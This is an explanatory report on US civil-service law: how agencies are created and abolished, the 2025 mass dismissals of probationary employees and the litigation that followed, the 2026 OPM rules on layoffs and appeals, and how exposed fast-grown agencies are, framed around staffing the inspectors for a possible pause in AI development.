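# Political reversal of fast-grown agencies and the exposure of recent hires

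## How federal agencies are created, staffed and cut

A political reversal is the undoing of an agency's capacity or purpose because the people in political control have changed. An agency's youth is one possible explanation for a reversal, along with weak legal footing and partisan dislike. The three often occur together, which makes them easy to confuse. In American politics, the newest offices and employees are often thought to go first when power changes hands, and there is some evidence for this. Soon after taking office in 2025, the second Trump administration dismissed about 25,000 people who were still on probation in their jobs, and its lawyers were still defending the dismissals before an appeals court in August 2026, according to Law360's *25K Workers 'Out Of Luck'*. But two of the best-known targets of 2025 were not new. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which polices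 lenders, had opened in 2011, and 18F, a team of software developers inside the government, dated from 2014.

This question matters in practice for a pause in AI development, meaning an agreed or legally imposed halt or slowdown in the development of the most capable AI systems. A pause could rest on a treaty, a national law, or a government-enforced agreement among companies. Any version would need people to check compliance by inspecting data centers, tracking chip sales and testing models. A government would probably hire these people quickly, because until it did, it would have to take the companies' word that they were complying. Many of the inspectors could therefore still be new at the next election. Agencies can grow that quickly. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) grew from 4,084 employees in fiscal year 1970 to 8,358 two years later, according to its staffing table.

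Most of the detailed evidence on reversals is American, because the best recorded recent ones took place in the United States. Even that record is incomplete. The government kept no tally of the firings that the administration later reversed, so Brookings' *How many people can the federal government lose before it crashes?* (2025) used news reports and press releases to count 25,747 of them.

### Who can create an agency, and who can end it

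The Constitution contains no procedure for creating agencies, as the Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Authority to Influence and Control Executive Branch Agencies* (2021) points out, but the Supreme Court has recognized that Congress has broad power to create them. Congress does so by passing a statute that establishes the agency, lists its duties and often sets its internal structure. Ending such an agency requires another statute.

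In 1973 President Nixon tried to close the Office of Economic Opportunity, an antipoverty agency, without new legislation. Congress had ordered the office to run its grant programs until June 1975 but had funded them only until June 1973. In January Nixon told Congress that he would request no money for the following year, and the head of the office instructed grantees to start winding down. A federal court in Washington blocked the shutdown. The court held that an agency head's responsibility for carrying out a program did not include the power to discontinue it, and that closing the office itself without new legislation was unlawful. The Congressional Research Service's *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* (2025), which recounts the case, describes the case law on this point as limited. Presidents and Congress have usually settled such disputes by bargaining, so courts have rarely ruled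 on them.

Many offices have no statute of their own. A department head can set one up under the housekeeping statute, a short general law that lets department heads regulate their department's business. In 1977 the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare created the Office of Human Development Services by combining that law with the power to delegate work to subordinates. A later secretary can normally undo such a decision in the same way. Similarly, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The President's Reorganization Authority*, a president may abolish an office that a president established, but may not reorganize the executive branch in violation of an act of Congress. 18F was one of the offices without a founding statute.

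A memo or an executive order can create an office in days, while a statute may take years or never pass. But an office created by memo or order can also be closed just as quickly.

A statute can also protect a task without protecting the unit or the people who perform it. Congress often gives a duty to the head of a department, who may assign it to any office in the department and later reassign it. The Secretary of Homeland Security moved the Federal Air Marshal Service out of the Transportation Security Administration in 2003 and back again in 2005, without a new law either time.

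Between 1932 and 1984, Congress periodically let presidents submit reorganization plans that took effect unless one or both chambers voted them down, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Reorganization Authority* (2025). Nixon created the EPA this way. Congress let the power lapse after the Supreme Court ruled that a single chamber could not veto executive action, so a president who wants a new regulator today cannot use it.

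### Yearly money

The statute that keeps an agency in existence does not provide the money to pay its staff. Most agencies get that money from appropriations, the sums Congress votes for each fiscal year, which since 1976 has started on October 1. Officials may not draw money from the Treasury unless a law permits it, and the Antideficiency Act forbids them to spend more than Congress has provided. The executive branch generally may not transfer money that Congress gave to one office for a particular job to another office.

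The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which works directly for the president, assembles the yearly budget request. Requests often call for much deeper cuts than Congress enacts. For fiscal year 1983, the EPA asked for a 12 percent cut to its operating budget and Congress enacted a 4 percent cut, according to *Potential impacts of reducing the Environmental Protection Agency's budget*. A proposed cut is therefore weak evidence that an agency is about to shrink. But Congress can defund an agency by leaving it out of a spending bill, which is far easier than finding the votes to repeal its statute.

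Much of the government shuts down when Congress doesn't pass a spending law in time. During the shutdown of autumn 2025, OMB announced more than 4,000 layoffs. Brookings describes them as legally doubtful from the start, and the courts later agreed. Congress then used its power to protect staff by barring layoffs for a few months. *OPM Seeks to Speed up Layoffs, Take Control of Appeals Processes* (McKenzie, 2026) reported that the ban was due to expire on February 13, 2026.

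Some agencies have income that doesn't depend on Congress's yearly vote. The CFPB gets its money through the Federal Reserve, while others collect fees or receive the proceeds of a particular tax. In fiscal year 2026, for example, the EPA has $987 million in tax receipts for cleaning up toxic waste sites, alongside a regular budget of $8.8 billion. Independent income removes the easiest way to defund an agency, but a later Congress can still rewrite the law that provides the income.

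### Who works there

Political appointees lead each agency. The president chooses them, and they ordinarily leave when the president does. The most senior need the Senate's approval. Others hold lower posts that involve policy decisions or a close and confidential relationship with the leadership. The Congressional Research Service's *Political-to-Career Conversions (“Burrowing In”)* (2024) describes how some appointees move into permanent jobs, often just before a new administration arrives. This is legal if they follow the ordinary hiring rules.

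For most of the last century, Congress could also protect the heads of certain commissions from dismissal. The Supreme Court largely ended that on June 29, 2026, when it overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent, and upheld Trump's firing of a member of the Federal Trade Commission. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* reports that the Court did not let him remove a member of the Federal Reserve's board.

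Nearly everyone else is career staff, who stay on from one president to the next. The Congressional Research Service's *Categories of Federal Civil Service Employment* (2026) puts the executive branch at about two million civilian employees and sorts them into three classes:

- The competitive service covers jobs that agencies fill by open competition on qualifications. It goes back to the Pendleton Act of 1883, which Congress passed to replace hiring by party loyalty and personal connection.
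- The excepted service covers jobs that agencies fill under special authorities, outside the standard competition. An agency that needs engineers by next month will look here first.
- The Senior Executive Service, which Congress created in 1978, consists of top managers. The great majority are career officials who often report directly to the appointees.

Career staff have had strong protection against dismissal for political reasons, at least after probation, but that protection is now weaker and less certain. In June 2026 Trump gave agencies one week to move about 8,000 career jobs with some connection to policy into a new class, Schedule Policy/Career, where staff can be dismissed almost at will (Wagner 2026, *Trump’s edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry*). The administration has also claimed a broader power, under Article II of the Constitution, to fire career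 staff regardless of civil service laws. Jesse Furman, a federal district judge in New York, rejected that claim in October (Wagner 2026, *Judge*), but one district judge's ruling is unlikely to settle the question.

Until 1978, the Civil Service Commission both wrote the personnel rules and heard appeals against them. Congress then split the work between the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which took over policy, and the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), which took over appeals, including those against dismissal. The MSPB was a panel of three members with its own administrative judges. An employee who lost there could go on to a federal court.

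Much of that split disappeared in the summer of 2026. Government Executive's *OPM finalizes rules expanding its power over RIFs, employee appeals* (2026) describes rules under which OPM itself decides appeals over layoffs, probation and suitability for federal work, and its final decisions cannot be appealed to a court. The change took effect for layoffs on September 2, according to Tully Legal's *What federal employees need to know*. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, argued that the board was too slow, with cases waiting months and sometimes years, and said that separate OPM staff would handle appeals. Government Executive attributes the backlog to the board's lack of a quorum after Trump fired one of its members in February 2025. Raymond Limon, a former member, objected that employees would lose the chance to cross-examine witnesses before an independent judge. His objection seems stronger than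 Kupor's argument when a new administration wants to eliminate an agency, because the president's own personnel director now has the final decision on appeals.

### Three forms of political reversal

Congress abolishes an agency by repealing the statute that created it. If no statute created the agency, an official can abolish it by revoking the decision that set it up. Nixon tried to abolish the Office of Economic Opportunity without Congress and failed. Congress abolished its successor, the Community Services Administration, by law in 1981.

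Hollowing out an agency leaves it in law but removes the staff, money or work it needs to function. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) is a clear example. Congress created it in 1972 to advise members on the likely effects of new technologies, and it grew fast, from a reported 42 staff in fiscal year 1974 to 151 in 1977. It produced some 750 assessments and other papers. In 1995, after control of Congress changed hands, lawmakers cut off its funding. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* reports funding of $21.3 million for fiscal year 1995, then $3.6 million to close the office, and none after February 1996.

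Congress never repealed the statute that established OTA, but the statute's survival did little for the office's staff. The 1995 funding law did refer to the "abolition" of the office when it assigned the leftover computers and library, according to a note in the U.S. Code (2002). In principle, Congress could revive OTA with a single line in a spending bill. The House tried to do so in 2019 with $6 million, but the final act contained no money for the office.

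The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) also doesn't fit the idea that new agencies are cut first, since it was 23 years old when it closed. Partisan dislike partly explains the closure, but complaints that OTA duplicated the work of other congressional offices went back to the 1970s. Among those who complained in 1979 was Jim Sasser, the Democratic senator whose subcommittee handled its budget.

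Redirection keeps an agency and much of its staff but changes its mission, reporting line or output. The standard example is the EPA from 1981 to 1983 under Anne Gorsuch, President Reagan's first administrator of the agency. Government Executive (2025) reports that she told business leaders she would ignore their violations of environmental law. The reorganization of those years also broke up the agency's Office of Enforcement, according to *EPA Under Siege* (2023), a history by EDGI, a group that monitors environmental policy.

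Thomasian, Rubin and Hoffman (1983), in *The Environmental Protection Agency*, an analysis for the Congressional Budget Office, tracked permanent full-time staff in four main programs at the agency: air, water, hazardous waste and toxic substances. Enforcement staff fell 33 percent, from 1,513 in 1981 to an estimated 1,011 in 1983, while other staff in those programs fell about 20 percent. The agency was shrinking and turning away from enforcement at the same time. Some of the shrinkage may have reflected a smaller workload. The analysts wrote that the water budget was falling partly because the EPA had nearly finished setting the discharge standards that Congress required and was passing more of the work to the states.

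The EPA's statutes remained in force throughout, and the agency kept most of its workforce, with total staff falling from 12,667 in fiscal year 1981 to 10,832 in 1983. Gorsuch, by then Anne Gorsuch Burford, resigned in March 1983 amid a scandal over the toxic waste program, as Bunk's *How Reagan’s EPA Chief Paved the Way for Trump’s Assault* recounts. Staffing took longer to recover than it had to fall, passing its 1981 level only in fiscal year 1986. By 1988, while Reagan was still president, the EPA had 14,442 staff.

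## Why recent hires can be dismissed first

Under Reagan, the EPA's enforcement staff took two years to shrink by a third. In early 2025, the second Trump administration dismissed more than 25,000 people across the government in less than a month. It could move that fast because it chose probationary employees, whom federal law protects far less than longer-serving ones.

### What probation means in law

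Probation is a trial at the start of a federal job, during which the agency can still decide not to keep the new hire. *Federal Workforce* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, describes probation as the final stage of hiring. In the competitive service, a statute requires probation, and Office of Personnel Management regulations set its length at one year. In the excepted service, the equivalent is called a trial period and can last two years.

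The most important date for an employee is when full appeal rights begin, which Congress set by statute. According to *Streamlining Probationary and Trial Period Appeals* (2025), the Office of Personnel Management's notice proposing new appeal rules, people in the competitive service get those rights after one year of continuous service. In the excepted service, veterans with a hiring preference also wait one year, and everyone else waits two. The longer wait matters for a new technical agency, which is likely to hire many of its specialists through the excepted service.

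Since 1912, Congress has let agencies dismiss established staff only for a cause that promotes "the efficiency of said service", with advance notice and a chance to reply in writing. It never gave probationary employees the same protection. Courts have held that they have no property interest in their jobs, and therefore no constitutional right to due process before losing them. For decades before 2025, they could appeal on only a few grounds. They could allege discrimination over party politics or marital status, or complain that the agency had skipped required steps when it dismissed them over something from before they were hired, such as a false statement on an application. A probationary employee who thought the agency had misjudged their work could not appeal on that basis.

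People with long careers in government can land back on probation. Anyone who becomes a supervisor or manager for the first time serves a new probationary period in that role, though by law the agency only moves those who fail it back to a job without supervisory duties. In the excepted service, the required one or two years of service must be continuous and in "the same or similar positions", so a government lawyer who moves to a quite different excepted job may have to start counting again.

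Employees who change jobs have more protection in the competitive service. Someone who has already completed a year of continuous service generally keeps full appeal rights, even if the new job comes with a new probationary period. In its notice, OPM says Congress granted this protection "inadvertently or not". Some employees on probation are therefore not easy to dismiss. Agencies did not always observe this distinction in 2025. Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Appeals Order Barring HR Office From Directing More Cuts* reported that the people they dismissed included recently promoted workers.

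Dismissing a probationary employee is also legally different from laying someone off. The dismissal is supposed to rest on a judgment about that employee. In a layoff, which federal law calls a reduction in force (RIF), the agency eliminates jobs because of a reorganization, a smaller budget or less work, and it must rank its staff by set rules to decide who goes. An administration that wants to cut headcount quickly therefore has reason to prefer dismissals, which require no ranking and leave most of those dismissed with almost no right to appeal.

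### The dismissals of February 2025

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025) gives the most detailed account of what happened, which Judge William Alsup reconstructed largely from OPM's emails. On January 20, 2025, inauguration day, OPM's acting director, Charles Ezell, told agencies to send in, by January 24, a list of every employee on probation and to decide promptly whether to keep them. OPM then asked for updated lists as often as once a day and required agencies to explain why they wanted to keep anyone.

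The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, had 435 employees, 20 of them on probation. Its chair, Jennifer Homendy, told OPM on January 24 that the board had decided to keep all 20. She wrote again on February 5, explaining that 13 of them were working on the midair collision in Washington, four on a crash in Philadelphia and two on a bridge collapse in Baltimore. Noah Peters, an OPM adviser, replied that it was "fine to exempt them".

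The Department of Justice had far more people on probation, 10,468, and it also kept them all. On February 11, OPM exempted several of the department's legal offices, including those that defend the government in court. According to a later message, the department and the White House relied on probationary lawyers to carry out the president's executive orders and defend them against legal challenges. Being new made employees easy to dismiss, but the administration kept these lawyers because it wanted their work.

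On February 12, OPM told agencies to finish their dismissals by the end of the next day, and it later extended the deadline to February 17. Agencies could keep high performers in "mission-critical" roles. For everyone else, OPM supplied a standard letter with blanks for the name, job title and dates. Every copy said the agency was acting "based on your performance". OPM told agencies that the letters had to cite shortcomings in performance or conduct, but that these did not need to appear in any earlier evaluation.

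Agencies dismissed 25,406 people, and Alsup wrote that the government's record mentioned no performance problems for any of them. The Internal Revenue Service's inspector general similarly found that 99.5 percent of the 7,300 probationary employees the tax agency fired had either ratings of at least "fully successful" or no rating, Defense One (2025) reported. The figure would be more informative without the unrated employees, since a missing rating is not evidence of good work. But a missing rating also doesn't support the dismissal letters' claims of poor performance.

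### What the courts did

Unions, nonprofit groups and the State of Washington sued OPM on February 19 in *AFGE v. OPM*, named after the largest federal employees' union. Alsup soon issued a temporary order finding that OPM's directive was probably unlawful. On March 4, OPM reissued its January memo with a disclaimer that agencies, not OPM, made the final decisions about their staff.

On March 13, Alsup ordered the Departments of Veterans Affairs, Agriculture, Defense, Energy, the Interior and the Treasury to reinstate the people they had dismissed. The order covered about 16,000 workers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump HR Office Illegally Directed Worker Firings, Judge Rules* (2025). Within hours, Judge James Bredar in Baltimore ruled against the administration on different grounds in a separate suit by nearly two dozen states. He found that the firings were large-scale layoffs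 and that the government had ignored the laws governing them, The Independent reported. His case involved more agencies, and the states put the number of affected workers at about 24,000.

The administration asked the Supreme Court on March 25 to step in, according to SCOTUSblog, and on April 8 the Court suspended Alsup's reinstatement order. The order rested on the nonprofits' claims, and the justices thought those groups had not shown a right to sue over other people's jobs. They did not decide whether OPM had broken the law. Government Executive's *Trump's mass probationary firings were illegal, judge concludes* (2025) describes how some agencies then fired people a second time, while others kept the staff they had taken back.

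On September 12, 2025, Alsup gave his final ruling on the unions' claims, which were still pending. He held that Congress had given each agency the power to hire and fire its own staff, and that OPM had taken over that power without authority. He also held that the directive was arbitrary, because it had people dismissed for poor performance without any review of how they had performed.

The government argued that OPM had only offered guidance. Its lawyers pointed to a December 2023 memo from the Biden administration that had also urged agencies to make good use of probation. Alsup found little resemblance, since the earlier memo had not demanded daily lists, set a deadline for dismissals, granted exemptions or supplied a letter with the reason already filled in. The exemptions seem to be the strongest evidence that OPM was giving orders. The safety board asked for one twice, which would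 have been unnecessary if agencies had been free to ignore OPM.

Alsup found the dismissals unlawful and would normally have ordered the agencies to give people their jobs back. He said he did not because the Supreme Court had made clear enough, in this case and others, that it would overrule lower courts that interfered with executive branch hiring and firing. Seven months had also passed, during which many of the dismissed employees had found other work and agencies had reorganized, so some of the old jobs no longer existed.

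Alsup instead ordered agencies to correct personnel files to show that the dismissals had nothing to do with performance, and to send each person a letter saying so. This has some practical value. Courthouse News reports an exchange in court about how a dismissed employee would explain, ten years later, that they had not been fired for cause. Agencies had already sent similar letters under an earlier order, but had added that they disagreed with the judge. This time Alsup barred such comments. An agency that had assessed a particular employee could leave that person's file unchanged if it submitted the evidence under oath.

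The final ruling, though, came too late to make much difference to an agency's capacity. Many of the dismissed employees had returned to work under the earlier orders, and some kept their jobs, but the final ruling did not require agencies to take anyone back. A new administration that expects to lose in court may reasonably conclude that it can dismiss employees anyway, as long as the case takes long enough.

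The challenges have since gone in different directions:

- The states' case is over. In September 2025 the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit held that the states had no standing to sue, and the lower court dismissed the suit, according to GAO. Bredar's view that these were really layoffs therefore never became a final judgment.
- The government's appeal against Alsup's ruling was still before the Ninth Circuit in August 2026. Law360 reports that its lawyers argued that OPM had acted within its powers, that Alsup had no jurisdiction, and that the workers were "simply out of luck".
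- Former probationary employees of the Interior Department, which dismissed about 1,700 people, and of the Department of Homeland Security, which dismissed 313, took the layoff argument to the Merit Systems Protection Board. The board decided that the firings were not layoffs and that it had no jurisdiction to review them. The employees challenged that decision in a third appeals court, the Federal Circuit, in July 2026, according to Doubleday (2026), in *Fired DHS, Interior probationary workers challenge MSPB ruling*.

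The dispute about jurisdiction probably matters most for the future. Congress set up special bodies to hear federal employment disputes, and OPM cites appeals court decisions that treat this system as the only route available, even for employees it offers no remedy. Alsup heard the unions' case partly because he thought these bodies had stopped working after Trump removed some of their leaders. Ninth Circuit judges sounded doubtful about the unions' case at an earlier hearing. Washington Examiner's *Appeals court skeptical of unions’ effort to reverse Trump federal worker firings* reports that one of them, Judge VanDyke, observed that "OPM didn't fire anybody itself" and asked why the unions had not challenged the agencies. If the government wins on this point, it may be very hard to get any court to review a mass dismissal of probationary employees, even if it was clearly illegal.

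### The rules since April 2025

While these cases were going on, Trump signed Executive Order 14284 on April 24, 2025. Employees had previously become permanent at the end of probation if their agency did nothing, but under the order their appointments expire unless the agency certifies, in the last 30 days of probation, that keeping them is in the public interest.

Probation dates back to at least 1884, when the new Civil Service Commission described a six-month period after which appointees left the service unless the government appointed them again. The reasons an agency can use have since widened from performance and conduct to include its own needs and interests, the goals of the agency or the government as a whole, and the efficiency of the service. It no longer has to tell the people it dismisses what was wrong with their work.

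These changes remove one of the two legal defects that Alsup found in the 2025 dismissals. OPM's letters gave a false reason because the old regulations allowed only certain kinds of reason. Under the new order, an agency could say openly that it no longer needs the work. The other defect, that OPM ordered the dismissals, also looks avoidable. Alsup's ruling expressly lets agencies dismiss anyone if they decide for themselves, don't use the standard letter and otherwise follow the law. Since the president picks the agency heads, a president could probably get the same result by asking each of them to make the dismissals.

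Because of the 30-day window, an outgoing administration apparently also can't certify its recent hires early. An employee six months into a one-year probation on inauguration day will need the new administration's approval to stay, and one hired on a two-year trial period may depend on that approval for much longer.

Executive Order 14284 also eliminated the old appeal procedures, and OPM repealed the regulations in June 2025. According to GAO, OPM held that probationary employees then had no right of appeal until it issued new rules. OPM published the final rule, *Streamlining Probationary and Trial Period Appeals* (2026), on August 3, 2026. It took effect on September 2 and doesn't cover dismissals that took effect before that date.

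The grounds for an appeal are much the same as before 2025: party politics, marital status, and the special steps for problems that predate the appointment. The rule also covers an agency's failure to certify someone. But OPM now decides the appeals, and only some employees can bring one. OPM's *Streamlining Probationary and Trial Period Appeals Frequently Asked Questions* lists four groups:

- people in their first year in the competitive service;
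- new supervisors and managers in the competitive service;
- people in the first year of an emergency appointment made during a national emergency;
- veterans in the first year of a special recruitment appointment in the excepted service.

Most other people in the excepted service have no appeal under this rule, although some may have rights under other laws. A software engineer hired through a special authority could therefore spend two years without even the narrow protection against political dismissal that a first-year clerk in the competitive service has.

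Those who can appeal have to file within 30 days and prove their case, usually on the written record. They can't use discovery, the process by which one side in a lawsuit obtains documents from the other. The agency must hand over everything it considered in its decision, which helps somewhat, but proof that a dismissal was political may well be in messages that nobody put in the file. The emails about exemptions in *AFGE v. OPM* became public only because of a lawsuit.

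Figures support OPM's complaint that the old appeals system was slow. The Merit Systems Protection Board had too few members to decide cases from January 2017 to March 2022, and again from April to October 2025. OPM (2026) notes that the board resolved only 55.8 percent of its cases within 120 days in fiscal year 2025, and says it will issue a first decision on probation appeals within 60 days. A right of appeal does little for someone who has to wait five years for a decision. Separate staff will decide the appeals under the new system, but OPM's director can reopen a decision before it becomes final. If OPM organized another mass dismissal, it would also be responsible for deciding the appeals.

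### How much of a growing agency is exposed

The exposed share is the fraction of an agency's staff on probation at a given time. It depends mostly on how fast the agency has been growing, and a short calculation gives a reasonable estimate.

Suppose that an agency's headcount multiplies by g each year, that a fraction a of its staff leaves each year, and that probation lasts T years. Take an agency that had 100 people T years ago. It now has 100 × g^T. Of the original 100, the number still there is 100 × (1 − a)^T, and all of them have finished probation. Everyone else joined within the last T years and is still on it. Dividing the first group by the total gives the share who are safe, and subtracting that from one gives the share who are exposed:

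exposed share = 1 − ((1 − a) / g)^T

With 8 percent of staff leaving each year, the results are:

| Yearly change in headcount | One-year probation | Two-year probation |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | 8% | 15% |
| Grows by a quarter | 26% | 46% |
| Grows by half | 39% | 62% |
| Doubles | 54% | 79% |
| Triples | 69% | 91% |

Growth affects the share of staff on probation much more than turnover does. Even if nobody ever left, an agency that doubled every year would have half its staff on a one-year probation. The length of probation also matters, so the choice between the competitive and excepted service can change the share of staff exposed to dismissal by 20 percentage points or more.

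The formula assumes that:

- growth and departures have been steady for at least T years;
- every new employee is new to government, with no earlier service that counts;
- everyone serves the same length of probation;
- nobody is on probation because of a promotion.

Hiring experienced civil servants from other agencies would lower the true figure, at least in the competitive service. In the early 1970s, the EPA's staff slightly more than doubled in two years, growing about 43 percent a year. If turnover was 8 percent and all recruits were new to government, about 36 percent of its staff would have been exposed under a one-year probation and 59 percent under a two-year one.

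The formula does not work for an agency that is younger than its own probation period. Unless the agency hired people with earlier service, none of its staff have finished probation, and the exposed share is 100 percent. For example, if a regulator opened 18 months before a change of president and hired everyone on two-year probation, its whole staff would still be on probation on inauguration day.

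Exposure also falls quickly once hiring slows. If an agency doubles every year and then stops growing, its exposed share drops from 54 to 8 percent within a year under a one-year probation. Under a two-year probation, it drops from 79 to 58 percent after one year and to 15 percent after two. An agency that expects a hostile successor therefore benefits considerably from hiring early, even if its final size is the same.

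The share of staff on probation varies widely among real agencies. The safety board's 20 probationary employees were just under 5 percent of its staff. GAO estimated the share at the end of 2024 at 5 percent in the Federal Aviation Administration, 22 percent in the EPA and 24 percent in the Department of Energy. These estimates are probably too high, because they include people on conditional appointments, some of whom may have finished probation.

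The exposed share is the share of employees an administration could easily dismiss, and it may dismiss far fewer. GAO counted about 282,000 probationary employees at eleven large agencies in 2025, while the February dismissals covered 25,406 people across the whole government. The two figures don't cover the same agencies, but they suggest that roughly one in ten probationary employees received a dismissal letter.

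GAO also compared how many people left those eleven agencies during 2025 for any reason. About 19 percent of probationary employees left, compared with 15 percent of all employees and about 14 percent of non-probationary employees. The gap is smaller than the publicity about the firings might suggest, and some of it would probably exist in any year, since new employees often quit. Most departures in both groups were voluntary, including those of people who accepted the administration's offer to resign later and be paid until then. Agencies forced out about 18 percent of the probationary employees who left, almost the same proportion as among all employees who left.

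The rates behind these averages varied widely between agencies. At the Department of Energy, 34 percent of probationary employees left, compared with 19 percent of the whole staff. At the Department of Defense, both rates were about 14 percent. At the Interior Department, probationary employees were less likely to leave than other staff, at 22 percent against 31 percent. That may reflect the seasonal workers in the national parks, whose jobs end every year. GAO's data also don't separate new hires from newly promoted supervisors, and its eleven agencies don't include the Treasury, whose tax agency fired 7,300 people. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how much the firings affected the newest staff, though they better support the conclusion that a government can lose many experienced people in the same year.

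### Does mass dismissal fit the purpose of probation?

There is a good case for probation, because a year of actual work shows much more of what someone can do than an interview or an exam. If dismissing a new employee were as hard as dismissing an established one, agencies would have to keep people they hired by mistake for decades, and might become too cautious about hiring. A Senate committee made this argument in 1978, when Congress wrote the current law. It called probation "an extension of the examining process" and thought it wrong to restrict an agency's power to remove people who did not perform acceptably.

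The usual complaint has been that agencies use probation too little. In 1922 the Civil Service Commission noted that only about 0.5 percent of new employees failed probation, and suspected that managers weren't evaluating them carefully. The Merit Systems Protection Board found in 2005 that supervisors tended to treat people on probation as if they were already permanent. GAO reported in 2015 that some supervisors didn't know when an employee's probation was about to end, and others hadn't had time to see the employee do all the important parts of the job. In a 2024 survey, 40 percent of federal employees said that poor performers in their unit usually stayed and kept underperforming.

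Taken by itself, the certification rule in Executive Order 14284 is a sensible answer to this problem because it forces someone to make a decision. The Biden administration's 2023 memo had recommended something similar, with reminders to supervisors four months and one month before probation ended. The Partnership for Public Service's *Streamlining Probationary and Trial Appeals* (2026), a comment on OPM's proposed rule from a nonprofit that works to improve government, also supports probation as a fair way to remove underperformers early, "when used appropriately".

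The February 2025 dismissals don't fit the purpose of a trial period, because OPM's deadlines left agencies almost no time to review how people had performed. The lists included people two weeks into a job, whom no supervisor could have learned much about, as well as people eleven months in. Performance played some part, because agencies could keep their best people in critical roles, but they were still supposed to dismiss very good employees in roles that OPM didn't consider critical.

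Defenders of the dismissals could argue that they were never really about performance, since voters had chosen a president who promised a smaller government and the newest employees had the weakest claim to stay. That is a serious argument for cutting staff, but it doesn't justify telling 25,000 people that their work was poor. Congress has provided a separate procedure for layoffs, under which recent hires often fare badly too. The new public-interest test makes ending someone's probation harder to distinguish from a layoff, because an agency can now do it simply to have fewer people or different work.

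When an agency uses probation to cut staff, whom it dismisses depends on when they were hired. An agency that hired 50 engineers last spring could lose all of them, while one that hired 50 equally good engineers five years ago could dismiss them only through a layoff or for cause.

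## The closure of 18F and the risk of temporary appointments

Until September 2026, the rules for layoffs, or reductions in force (RIFs), favored people with permanent jobs and long service. Those rules did not help the staff of 18F, because the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing, closed their whole office at once.

### How agencies ranked staff until September 2026

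OPM's *5 CFR Part 351* set the rules for the layoffs of 2025. An agency first defined a competitive area, the part of the organization in which employees competed to keep their jobs. It then grouped jobs in that area that had the same grade and occupation and similar duties, so a software engineer didn't compete with an accountant. Employees in the competitive service also didn't compete with those in the excepted service.

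The agency then ranked everyone in the group, in this order:

1. By tenure. Group I held career employees who had finished probation. Group II held people on probation and "career-conditional" employees, who are usually in the first few years of a permanent job. Group III was mostly people on term appointments, which have a fixed end date and give no permanent tenure.
2. By veterans' preference. Within each tenure group, veterans with a service-related disability of at least 30 percent came first, then other eligible veterans, then everyone else.
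3. By years of service, with extra years for good performance. An "outstanding" rating was worth 20 years, the next level down 16, and "fully successful" 12. The agency averaged the last three ratings and added the result to the employee's actual service.

Suppose an office has five software engineers with interchangeable jobs, all in the competitive service and past probation. The table shows how they rank under the old rules and the rules that replaced them in 2026.

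| Engineer | Appointment | Years of service | Recent ratings | Old rules: years with credit | Old rank | New rules: points | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Career | 12 | Three fully successful | 24 | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| Baker | Career | 6 | Three outstanding | 26 | 2 | 21 | 1 |
| Clark (veteran) | Career | 4 | Three fully successful | 16 | 1 | 12 | 4 |
| Davis | Career-conditional | 2 | Two outstanding | 22 | 4 | 21 | 3 |
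| Evans | Term | 3 | Three outstanding | 23 | 5 | 21 | 2 |

Under the old rules, Clark ranked first despite having the lowest total because Clark was the only veteran in group I. Baker ranked above Adams because better ratings made up for six fewer years of service. If the office had cut two jobs, it would have released Evans and then Davis. Evans had a perfect record and more credited years than Davis, but term employees stayed in group III regardless of their ratings.

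### What OPM changed

OPM's *Reduction in Force* (2026) replaced this system on September 2, 2026, with the stated aim of putting performance ahead of tenure and length of service. Under the new scoring, which Kupor (2026) explains in *Final Regulations on Reduction in Force*, each outstanding rating is worth seven points, the next level five, and fully successful three. Veterans get three or five more points. The agency ranks people by their total and uses tenure and length of service only to break ties. An employee on a term appointment of more than a year who has finished probation generally ranks alongside career-conditional staff.

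Evans therefore moves from last place to second. Baker, Davis and Evans all have 21 points. Baker ranks first as a career employee, and Evans ranks above Davis with one more year of service. If the office cut two jobs now, it would lose Adams, who has been there for 12 years, and Clark, the veteran.

The change helps recent hires who have finished probation. If an employee has only one rating, the agency counts it three times, so someone with a single outstanding rating gets the same 21 points as a colleague with three. But people still on their initial probation or trial period, or on appointments of a year or less, are no longer ranked at all. An agency can now lay them off without comparing them with anyone, or keep them while it releases someone with 20 years of service.

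Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, urged OPM to withdraw the rule. It argued that Congress had required agencies to give "due effect" to tenure, veterans' preference, length of service and performance in order to limit favoritism. Performance ratings do depend on supervisors' opinions, and an administration can pressure supervisors. The risk is probably small in a new president's first months, when nearly all the ratings that count date from the previous administration, but it grows later in the term.

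OPM could also take over layoff appeals from the Merit Systems Protection Board without a new law. OPM's *Reduction in Force Appeals* (2026) argued that Congress had never granted a right to appeal a layoff in the civil service statutes, and that the board heard such cases only because OPM's regulations allowed it.

### When the whole office is the competitive area

A ranking determines who gets the jobs that remain. If an agency abolishes every job in the competitive area, even the highest-ranked people leave.

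The boundary of the competitive area can therefore determine whether an employee keeps a job when an office closes. Suppose the five engineers' office closes, but the competitive area includes nine other offices. Under the old rules, a senior engineer such as Adams might have been able to take the job of someone with lower standing in one of those offices, a right known as "bump and retreat". If the competitive area includes only the closed office, Adams has nobody to displace.

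The 2026 rules replaced bump and retreat with a single, similar right to another job, which covers only the competitive service unless an agency extends it. They also made it easier to close a whole unit, because an agency no longer has to rank employees if every job in an area will end within 180 days. The old rules required it to release people by tenure group and veterans' preference even then, though this only affected who left first.

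An agency can treat any distinct unit on its organization chart as a competitive area. It needs OPM's approval to draw or significantly change the boundary less than 90 days before sending layoff notices. Kupor tells agencies not to manipulate boundaries to target particular employees. That is a weak safeguard when the administration as a whole wants the unit closed, because OPM approves the boundary and decides the appeals.

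### How GSA closed 18F

The Obama administration launched 18F inside GSA in March 2014 with a group of technologists from a White House fellowship. The team took its name from GSA's address, 1800 F Street, and charged other agencies for help building or buying software. By its tenth anniversary, it had completed 455 projects, according to Federal News Network's *After rocky history, GSA shuts down 18F office*.

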